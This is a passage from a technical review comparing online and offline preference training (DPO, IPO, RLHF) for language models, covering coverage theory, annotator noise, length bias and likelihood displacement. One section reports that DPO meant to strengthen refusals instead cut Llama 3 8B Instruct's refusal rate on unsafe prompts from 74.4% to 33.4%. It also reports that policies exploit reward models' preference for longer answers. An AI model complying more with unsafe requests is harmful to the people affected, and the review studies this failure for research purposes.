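*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) also kept DPO fixed and changed only the source of the preference pairs. Li and Khashabi used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and, like Sun and colleagues, sampled the models' own responses before training. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best source depended on the task. Training on its own responses gave higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates on maths (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while training on other models' responses gave higher win rates on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Li and Khashabi suggest that open-ended tasks have many different good answers, which a single model's samples may not cover. Each category contains few of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so the 3-point differences are less certain than the paper's conclusion implies.

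Over all the prompts, the two sources came out almost level, and an equal mixture beat both:

| AlpacaEval 2, trained on UltraFeedback prompts | Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Other models' responses | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Own responses | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 29.4 |

Every run used the same number of pairs, so the mixture's better result was not due to more data. Training on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, gave the same pattern.

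*AIR* (2025) found a similar advantage for mixtures but a different order for the pure sources, with static pairs from other models about a point ahead of pairs from the model itself. It also started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, and it used four responses from that model and four from other models for each prompt. Pairing one of the model's own responses with each of the four others worked best, beating pairs from other models by 1.4 points and pairs from the model itself by 2.6.

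The way the studies chose their pairs may explain the reversal. Li and Khashabi took the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples for the model's own pairs, but had only two responses per prompt from the other models. This gave the model's own pairs a wider gap in quality. In *AIR*, all the datasets had the same distribution of gaps, which removed that advantage. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and differences of a point or so could easily reverse.

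### An offline win with a reward model

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report that resampling during training did worse than sampling once beforehand when they trained EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. For the offline version, the model generated 64 responses to each prompt before training, and a separate reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response with the score closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one.

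On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved the model's average score by about 0.6 points within 200 updates and kept the gain. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more. The proposed explanation is that online training creates a feedback loop in which the policy keeps adapting to the reward model's biases, while offline training uses the reward model only once, on responses from the original policy.

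That mechanism is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. Lanchantin and colleagues and Xu, Li and colleagues also used reward models separate from the policy, and online training still did better in both cases. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also cite Pan and colleagues' proof about online DPO, but the proof doesn't apply here because the policy also wrote the chosen responses.

The online run was also at a disadvantage because, to save computing time, it sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 only 1.8. The online pairs therefore had worse chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than that of the rejected ones. The tasks were mostly tests of knowledge and language, where preference training changed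 little in any version. The difference in question is less than 1% of the starting score of 65.0. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call their result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method.

On balance, their paper favors training a model on its own responses. When they trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of responses written by Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains mostly shrank or disappeared, though Danish improved slightly more with Aya's pairs in the multilingual run. They conclude that the gains depend on which model wrote the responses and not on the responses' quality. But Aya is a much weaker model, scoring 48.4 on the Danish tasks, and they sampled it at a temperature of 0.1, against 0.7 for EuroLLM. A low temperature makes sampling less random, so Aya's 64 responses to a prompt were probably very similar and made poor pairs.

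### Annotator errors, length and tuning

Online training depends more on its annotator than offline training does, because the annotator's preferences shape every new batch. The experiment with flipped labels by Zhang and colleagues shows the effect round by round:

| Win rate against the starting model (%) | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6 | 66.0 | 52.1 |
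| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 24.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 57.6 | 18.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3 | 67.2 | 16.8 |

Iterative DPO's final lead is 6 points with clean labels, but only about one point when 30% of the labels are flipped. When 45% are flipped, every round makes the model worse. Labels that noisy are an extreme case, but a developer with an unreliable annotator may get better results from offline training.

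The clean-label column also shows that which method does better can depend on the length of the run. Each round used a third of the prompts, and after the first round iterative DPO was 26 points behind. A study that stopped there would have found offline training clearly ahead. Similarly, in Guo and colleagues' curve, online DPO moved ahead only after 4,000 updates.

Length bias is harder to remove. Guo and colleagues' online models wrote longer responses, which human raters and language models both tend to prefer. When the researchers grouped summaries by length, online DPO still had the highest quality within each group, so length does not account for all of its lead on summarization. On the helpfulness task, telling the annotator to prefer short answers cut the average response from about 120 tokens to 90 and lowered the quality score from 4.08 to 3.72, compared with 3.44 for offline DPO.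 The shorter model was still ahead, but much of the measured advantage can depend on the length of the online model's responses.

Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model also gave higher scores to longer responses, and responses grew longer during their online chat runs. They chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval 2 applies its own length correction, but the policy was still trained on the uncorrected reward. Li and Khashabi tested whether on-policy pairs help with maths and coding only because the answers are long. They found no larger advantage on longer responses, which supports their view that the type of task matters more than length.

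Tuning effort is the confound that is hardest to judge from published results. Online runs often needed special adjustments before they worked at all. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO would suddenly diverge, and they stabilised it by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits its step size when gradients are tiny. Xu, Li and colleagues first trained BPO with a single LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, but BPO's constantly moving reference made training deteriorate within the first 40 updates. They had to train five adapters together and merge them.

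A developer who copies the loss without these adjustments could easily find that online training does worse. Comparisons could also be biased in favor of online training, since researchers have more reason to fix a failing run of their own method than to improve its baseline. Sun and colleagues trained every model on every kind of pair with a beta of 0.01 and the same learning rate, but identical settings do not solve the problem either. Responses from one model tend to be more alike than responses from a varied pool, so the best settings for the two kinds of data probably differ. It would be fairer to tune the settings for each data source separately with the same number of trial runs, but none of these studies reports doing that.

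## Why sampling from the current model helps

Online training does better than offline training when a strong language model or an automatic checker judges the policy's new responses, because each judgment adds information that the old dataset didn't contain. But online training also does better when no new information comes in. Developers often fit a reward model to human preference pairs and use it to score the policy's responses, while an offline learner trains on the same pairs directly. Both learners then have the same evidence about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online training can only lose some of that evidence, because the reward model summarizes the pairs imperfectly and sampling from a policy adds no information about people's preferences.

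In an ideal case, training a policy with DPO provably gives the same result as fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it. This case assumes that reward models and policies can express exactly the same preferences, and that training always finds the best fit. Fitting the reward model is then the same problem as fitting DPO's implicit rewards, and optimising a policy against that reward model gives the DPO policy. This holds however few preference pairs there are and however badly they represent good responses.

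Real training doesn't behave this way. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings and starting checkpoint for offline and online training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the offline pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became the new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the preference data. A round of online DPO even improved a policy that had already trained offline on the same pairs used to fit the reward model.

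### Five explanations

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested five possible reasons for the gap. They used four public preference datasets: Reddit summaries, helpfulness dialogues, harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on each dataset and treated its preferences as the ground truth.

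The golden model relabelled the original pairs. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained on these pairs with the IPO loss. A second preference model of the same size trained on the same pairs and then judged the online policy's new responses. The online policy therefore had no extra access to the golden model's preferences during training. After training, the golden model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong policy.

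Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Both improved at first and then got worse as they moved further from that model. The online policies generally did better at the same divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. Tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because the offline runs covered a range of learning rates, betas and training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration that earlier work had tuned on summaries.

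The first explanation is that online training uses a wider variety of responses. To test it, researchers saved every labeled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them from the same starting point. Although this policy trained on the same responses as the online one, it did little better than a policy trained offline in the ordinary way. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. So most of the advantage came from training on each response at about the time the policy would have written it.

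On the Chatbot Arena data, however, the shuffled replay came close to online training. Light shuffling also did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that a generator many updates out of date works about as well as a current one. The comparison is also not exact, because the optimum of the IPO loss depends on the opponents, which come from the whole run in the shuffled data but from the current policy in online training.

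The second explanation is poor data quality. Tang and colleagues used the final online policies to write both responses in every pair, labeled the pairs with the golden model, and trained offline for 20,000 updates. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policies that had written the data. Training on pairs that compared an early online policy (after 800 updates) with the final one also worked poorly. Training on pairs that compared the SFT model with the early online policy worked about as well as training on the original dataset. Apparently, at least one response in each pair has to be close to what the policy writes when training starts. Geng and colleagues similarly found that training on pairs from two much stronger models made their student model worse.

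Another test replaced the ranking loss with plain imitation of the better response. Online training still did better than offline training on two of the three datasets, but on the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training did as well or better. With this loss, however, the shuffled replay matched online training. The order of the data seems to matter much more when the loss also makes some responses less likely.

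The last test used larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, with the same preference model. The gap between online training and the shuffled replay narrowed on two of three datasets, and the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. The comparison is rough because the larger models trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps. It does not show whether the order of the data would matter for models as large as those laboratories now train.

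### Better at ranking, worse at writing

The remaining explanation, that offline policies are poor at ranking responses, doesn't seem to explain why they write worse ones. A policy can rank two responses by preferring the one with the higher implicit reward. Separate preference models ranked responses better than policies of the same size, but improving a policy's ranking didn't improve its writing. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked only about half the pairs correctly, no better than chance. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with response quality.

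In the running example, if the dataset compares only A with B, a policy can rank every pair correctly and still nearly always write C, the worst response. If the dataset compares only B with C, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 ranks every pair incorrectly, because B has fallen further from its reference probability of 0.5 than C has from 0.3. Yet this policy nearly always writes A, the best response.

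The pairs an online policy trains on keep changing, because as soon as it gets slightly better at ranking its current samples, it starts generating different ones. Tang and colleagues found that no policy, online or offline, could rank its own samples significantly better than chance. If preferences fit on a single scale, the optimal policy would rank its own samples perfectly, so all of these policies were probably far from the optimum. Theories that assume training reaches the optimum may not fully explain what happened.

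### The coverage argument

Tang and colleagues used "coverage" for the variety of responses in a dataset, but theorists define it more exactly. The coverage constant $C$ is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the source of the training data. A small constant means good coverage. In the running example, the optimal policy writes A with probability 0.47 and the reference model writes it with probability 0.20, so $C$ is about 2.4. If half of the optimal policy's responses were of a kind that the source writes once in 10,000 responses, $C$ would be 5,000.

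The argument for fresh samples then has five steps:

1. Preference pairs determine the policy's relative preferences only among the kinds of responses that the source writes.
2. For other responses, the policy depends on how the network generalises, and its errors can be large.
3. Training moves the policy towards responses that are rare in the source, so more of its output falls where the errors are large.
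4. If the policy samples its own responses and an annotator judges them, it gets labels in exactly that region.
5. The corrected policy is closer to the best one, so its next samples are more informative still.

*The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, proves that offline training with DPO or IPO needs global coverage for a guarantee. This means that the source of the training responses must give a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might generate. Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model generates only two.

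For example, suppose the first two responses each have a reward of 0 and a reference probability of one half, and beta is 1. The optimal policy is then the reference model. If DPO makes both implicit rewards too low by 0.1, the two probabilities fall to 0.452, and the remaining 0.095 goes to the third response. This error doesn't change the DPO loss, because the margin between the first two responses is still correct. If the third response has a reference probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite. With a more realistic reference probability of $10^{-20}$, it is still about 4, so a small error on the responses in the data moves the policy far from the reference model.

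In RLHF, the KL penalty acts on the policy's own responses, and Song and colleagues derive a limit on how far such a policy can drift. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Moving away from the reference model can then gain at most $2R'$ in reward. The trained policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which has no penalty, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

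The data therefore needs to cover only the policies within this distance, a weaker condition called local coverage. In both cases, the upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to the coverage constant times the typical error of the rewards on the training data. The answer to the puzzle is that RLHF gets the smaller, local constant, even though its reward model learned from the same pairs.

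This is a worst-case answer, though. A 200-token response can easily have a reference probability of $10^{-60}$, which makes the global constant at least $10^{60}$. No real dataset comes close to meeting the condition for offline training, yet offline DPO still works much of the time. One reason, according to Song and colleagues, is that when responses share features, a policy can learn from the pairs which features are good and raise the probability of an excellent response that appears in none of the pairs. The local constant can also be large, because a modest KL divergence still allows a very large ratio on a single response.

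A better test is their method HyPO, which trains with DPO on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. Nobody judges these samples, so any improvement has to come from controlling the policy's drift:

| Reddit summaries | Win rate (%) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

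Unlabelled samples gave a gain of 4 to 6 points, which is good evidence that part of the online advantage comes from better regularisation. HyPO still did worse than PPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain everything and suggest that the learned reward model may also generalise better.

### How each round can improve the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse the last two steps. Their algorithm is iterative DPO with a fixed reference model, and each round trains only on $n$ new pairs from the current policy. A list of numbers, or parameters, describes each policy, and the error $r$ is the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the best policy. Write $C(r)$ for the worst coverage constant among policies within distance $r$. Leaving out some conditions,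 the bound on the error after round $k$ has the form

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $c$ collects the factors that don't change between rounds. A smaller error improves the coverage, which makes the next error smaller again.

For illustration, let $C(r) = e^{2r}$, an upper bound that always holds in their setting. Start with an error of 3 and choose the batch size so that $c/n$ is 0.005. The offline learner draws all its pairs from the starting policy, so its coverage constant stays at 403:

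| Batches labelled | Error bound, on-policy | Error bound, offline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

By the same formula, the offline learner would need more than 300 batches to reach 0.08. On-policy training also slows after the third batch. By then coverage is nearly perfect, and the remaining error comes from the limited number of noisy labels in each batch.

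Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case any offline method needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach a target error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the constant at the start. They summarise the on-policy requirement as $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the offline requirement is 10,000$C$ pairs and the on-policy requirement is 4.6$C$.

The full result gives on-policy training a smaller advantage. It needs the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $R$ limits how far the best policy can be from the starting one. With $R = 10$ and $C = 20{,}000$, the logarithmic term is 138,000 and the other is a million, so on-policy training needs about a million pairs. Offline training needs about 200 million, or 200 times as many. Any method needs many labels to get a precise estimate from noisy comparisons, but on-policy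 sampling avoids multiplying that number by $C$. This helps most when the starting model rarely writes what the best policy would.

The analysis also implies that the middle rounds can use smaller batches, under an extra condition on how quickly coverage improves. A developer would then spend most of the labelling budget on the first rounds, when coverage is poor, and on the last round, which sets the final precision.

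Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and gained 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points over three rounds of on-policy DPO. It finished at 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes over a fixed dataset, but the on-policy run also had new pairs to learn from in every round. The shrinking gains are consistent with fast convergence, although win rate doesn't measure distance from the best policy.

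### How well the premises hold

**Bradley–Terry preferences.** The theory assumes them, so it doesn't cover annotators whose preferences are circular.

Kim and colleagues assume that each label comes from the true preference probabilities. If a reward model provides the labels, the policy converges to the reward model's preferences instead. This limits how well the theory explains the original puzzle, where the reward model was trained only on the offline pairs. In that case, fresh labels correct the policy's errors relative to the reward model, but not the reward model's own errors. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, so steps 4 and 5 weaken as the policy reaches the responses that matter most.

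The theory covers linear softmax policies, which multiply the reference probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that the best policy has this form and that each round finds the exact minimum of a convex loss. But a neural network's features change as it learns, and its training takes a limited number of small steps.

This premise probably matters, because the theory doesn't predict the result of the shuffled replay. The pooled pairs from an online run contain at least as much information as the last batch alone, so a learner that found the exact minimum on them should do about as well as the online learner, whatever their order. Tang and colleagues' policies trained on the shuffled pairs did much worse. A small network may lack the capacity to fit early and late pairs at once, and shuffling mixes the late pairs, which matter for the final policy, with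 early ones that no longer do. Shuffling hurt larger models less, which fits this explanation.

The error bound shrinks only if the batches are large enough. With batches a fifth of the size in the example above, the bound after the first round would be 3.18, higher than at the start. The required batch size grows with $C$, which can grow exponentially with $R$, so a model that rarely writes a good response may never improve by training on its own samples. This may be why Phi-2 got worse when Sun and colleagues trained it on its own responses. Guo and colleagues made progress with batches of only 128 pairs, but their loop takes one small step per batch instead of solving for a new policy from scratch, so the threshold may not apply to it.

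### Pushing down a policy's own mistakes

The effect of preference labels depends on coverage, meaning which responses get labels, and on the loss. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separate these two factors in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They call any part of an update that lowers the probability of a response a negative gradient. DPO and PPO both have one, but imitation of good responses doesn't.

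In one experiment with a known true reward, the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. Drawing fresh samples more often sped up learning, and so did the negative gradient. Online DPO, which has both, learned faster and ended up better than offline DPO, PPO and online imitation. In another experiment, the reward favoured responses close to the dataset's average length of 203, which the starting model often wrote. There, neither fresh samples nor the negative gradient made much difference.

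The coverage argument predicts this pattern, since $C$ is large in the first experiment and small in the second. Developers can also use the argument to guess in advance whether online training is worthwhile. If the starting model already writes good responses often, imitating the best ones may be enough.

Tajwar and colleagues explain the speed of these methods by the way they move probability. Imitation minimises the forward KL divergence from the best policy, which penalises the model for missing any good response. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises a form of the reverse KL divergence, which lets it concentrate on a few good responses. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 and should have 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. With a separate adjustable weight for each response, one small gradient step changes those weights in these proportions:

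| Current probability | Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 | +0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.55 | −0.43 |

Forward KL boosts the rare response most. Reverse KL favours the good response that the policy already writes fairly often, and can quickly make it common. DPO doesn't minimise reverse KL directly, but Tajwar and colleagues prove that a negative gradient has a similar concentrating effect when the rejected responses are suitable.

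Sampling from the current policy helps because an annotator separates its worse responses from its better ones. Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples isn't useful by itself, as Pan and colleagues showed in their analysis of online DPO with fixed chosen responses. Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger result for a linear variant of SPIN, a method that always prefers a human demonstration to the policy's own response. On average, the variant's updates are exactly those of supervised fine-tuning.

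Once that has happened, a fresh rejected response is more useful than an old one because it is a mistake the policy currently makes. Lowering the probability of a kind of response the policy no longer writes, or doesn't write yet, removes no current mistakes and can have side effects on other responses. This may be why shuffling harmed Tang and colleagues' contrastive runs but not their imitation runs, since a good response is worth imitating at any stage. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by shuffling only the rejected responses.

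### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues doubt that any of these accounts is enough. HyPO's KL penalty didn't close the whole gap, and SimPO does well without a reference model. More training data doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the win rate hardly changed when they nearly tripled the number of prompts in online training.

Their own explanation starts from the observation that reward models generalised better than policies. They trained both from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, adding only one output layer to the reward models. The reward models ranked held-out pairs better than the policies' implicit rewards did, and were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which a policy memorised flipped labels and a reward model of the same size did not.

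A reward model only has to judge a finished text. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its probability for that word must reflect the quality of every possible continuation. In the ideal case with an entropy bonus and no reference model, the policy's score for a token $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \,\text{starting with}\, s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

The reward $r$ may be a simple function even when this sum over continuations is very complicated. With DPO, the policy must learn the complicated function directly from the preference pairs. Online training first learns the simple reward, then uses computation (sampling and scoring) to find the corresponding policy. It therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, which lets it learn more from the same human data.

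The hypothesis predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- **Easier writing.** The policy wrote summaries of only two words. A round of online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most.
- **Harder judging.** They replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the response in the same order. A reward model can predict this score well only if it knows the reference text, and a model that knew the text could simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

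The results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. A dataset covers two-word summaries much better than full ones because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so the coverage argument also implies that fresh samples should help less. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model scored summaries without seeing the reference text, so its labels were probably poor. Poor labels would spoil online training under any of these explanations.

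An experiment with reward models of different sizes gives stronger support. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better, so judging summaries doesn't seem to need a large model. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger online advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, but they did not test this.

The explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. A reward model that generalises better than the policy can provide useful labels for responses outside the original data. These labels matter more when the original data has poor coverage, and the loss determines how they change the policy. HyPO's result suggests that fresh samples help even without labels, but it still falls short of PPO, and the reward model may explain some of that gap. No study has measured all of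 these contributions in the same setup.

### Exploration bonuses

All of these mechanisms work only if the policy sometimes writes a good response. If it writes a certain kind of excellent response once in a million samples, a run that labels 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of including one. The policy can therefore improve on its usual responses without ever sampling the better kind during training.

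An exploration bonus rewards the policy for trying responses whose quality is still uncertain. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO) adds such a bonus to the online DPO loss, as a term that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model. This moves the policy towards less usual responses unless the labels so far favour others. XPO's guarantee doesn't require the starting model to cover the best policy well, but it assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a model that can represent that policy. In practice, exploration is difficult because most unusual responses are bad and reward models are least reliable on unusual text. Kim and colleagues add that many exploration methods have objectives that are hard to optimise, and that ordinary on-policy sampling brings large gains without them.

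They propose an alternative in which the current policy generates half of the responses and the other half come from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to represent every feature well. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on $C$. Data from outside the policy can therefore replace exploration if it covers what the policy would miss. Computing the ideal distribution requires considering every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model. Adding responses from other models is a crude substitute, and it may partly explain why Li and Khashabi got their best results from an equal mixture of a model's own responses and those of others.

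## What happens to probabilities, entropy and length during training

A ranking loss depends on the gap between two responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one with −52, and training moves them to −55 and −70. The log-ratios are then −5 and −18, so the margin rises from 0 to 13. With a beta of 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.241, even though the model is about 148 times less likely to write the chosen response than before training.

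The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall during training even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper considers it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

A small fall in the probability of chosen responses is normal. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses resemble the model's own samples, so their average log-ratio tends to be negative too. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Rafailov and others concluded from this argument that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of chosen responses. The argument doesn't show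 this if the reference model also wrote the rejected responses, since those alone can make the overall average negative. But in the running example, with pairs from the reference model and Bradley–Terry labels, even the optimal policy has an average log-ratio of −0.04 on chosen responses, against −0.45 on rejected ones.

Real runs often go much further than that. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) confirmed that the decline gets worse the longer a model undergoes supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which fits the KL argument.

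### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between training examples or on the complexity of long responses. Razin's team removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts:

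| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and another spelling of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No and Never, and other spellings of Sure |

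The damage was catastrophic when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. The reason lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and stores another list $W_z$ for every token $z$ in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists. To widen the margin, training moves the hidden state in the direction $W_w - W_l$, from the rejected token towards the chosen one, and every other token gains or loses according to how well it lines up with that direction:

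$$\Delta\,\text{score}(z) \propto \langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

Suppose the only feature is how negative a word is, with −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 2 for Never. The direction from Never to No is −1, and a step in that direction changes the scores by +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. No has gained on Never, as intended, but Yes has gained on both. Real models have thousands of features, and training also changes the token lists themselves, which pushes No back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

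For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score. With $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ for the hidden states at each position of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

A high score predicts a large fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses. When three models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the order of the scores matched the order of the falls exactly. With low scores, the chosen responses became more likely. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

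In the most worrying experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and was then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and compliant answers became more likely. Training on human-labelled responses from other models avoided the problem, as did keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

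### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe a second route by which probability goes astray, which needs no similarity between the responses. Consider one position in the rejected response, and write $\pi_i$ for the current probability of token $i$. One step of size $\eta$ to lower the probability of the rejected token changes the scores as follows, if training can adjust them freely:

$$\Delta z_{\text{rejected}} = -\eta\,(1-\pi_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,\pi_i \;\text{ for every other token}$$

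The token that is already most likely gets the largest boost. Suppose there are four possible tokens and $\eta$ is 1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After rejecting token 4 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| After rejecting token 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Rejecting the unlikely token lowers its probability by less than 0.04, but the most likely token gains 0.11 because tokens 2 and 3 also lose probability. Rejecting the most likely token instead spreads the probability it loses over all the others. This is why rejected responses that are already improbable do the most harm.

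DPO's weighting does little to stop it. In the opening example, the rejected response has become 66 million times less likely, but DPO still pushes on the pair with 43% of the initial strength. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also attributes squeezing to these "easy negatives", whose gradient DPO doesn't suppress enough.

The chosen response partly protects against squeezing. Where both responses share the same preceding text, the update for the chosen token lowers the other tokens' scores by exactly as much as the update for the rejected token raises them, so those scores don't change. After the responses diverge, these increases are no longer cancelled, so most of the squeezing happens in the later parts of the rejected text and spreads to similar text through the shared weights.

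To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of responses, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses and unrelated sentences. All of them became less likely. They then recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, a faster rise than supervised fine-tuning had produced for the chosen responses. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern for programming tasks. These tokens do not necessarily form good answers, since DPO only reinforces what the model was already likely to write. Ren and Sutherland suspect that this reinforcement is one cause of the repeated phrases that some models produce after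 preference training.

One proposed remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. The resulting model was slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons with a model trained the ordinary way when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude was.

The same reasoning may explain the advantage of online training. The current policy usually assigns fairly high probability to a response it has just written, so rejecting that response causes little squeezing. The refusal experiment shows that this protection is limited, because a model's own samples can be too similar to each other. In the maths runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, where every pair had one correct and one wrong answer, the log-probabilities of chosen responses did not fall substantially in online or semi-online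 training. The tasks differ considerably, but together the results suggest that on-policy pairs are safe when the two responses differ in the property being trained.

### Ranking accuracy

The loss can also fall without the policy ranking the pairs correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is stricter than comparing implicit rewards, which only requires the ratio of chosen to rejected probability to be higher than under the reference model. Widely used models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models scored 53% to 54% with probabilities averaged per token, and 40% to 42% with full probabilities, which penalise long responses.

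In the same study, DPO training of three models had flipped fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

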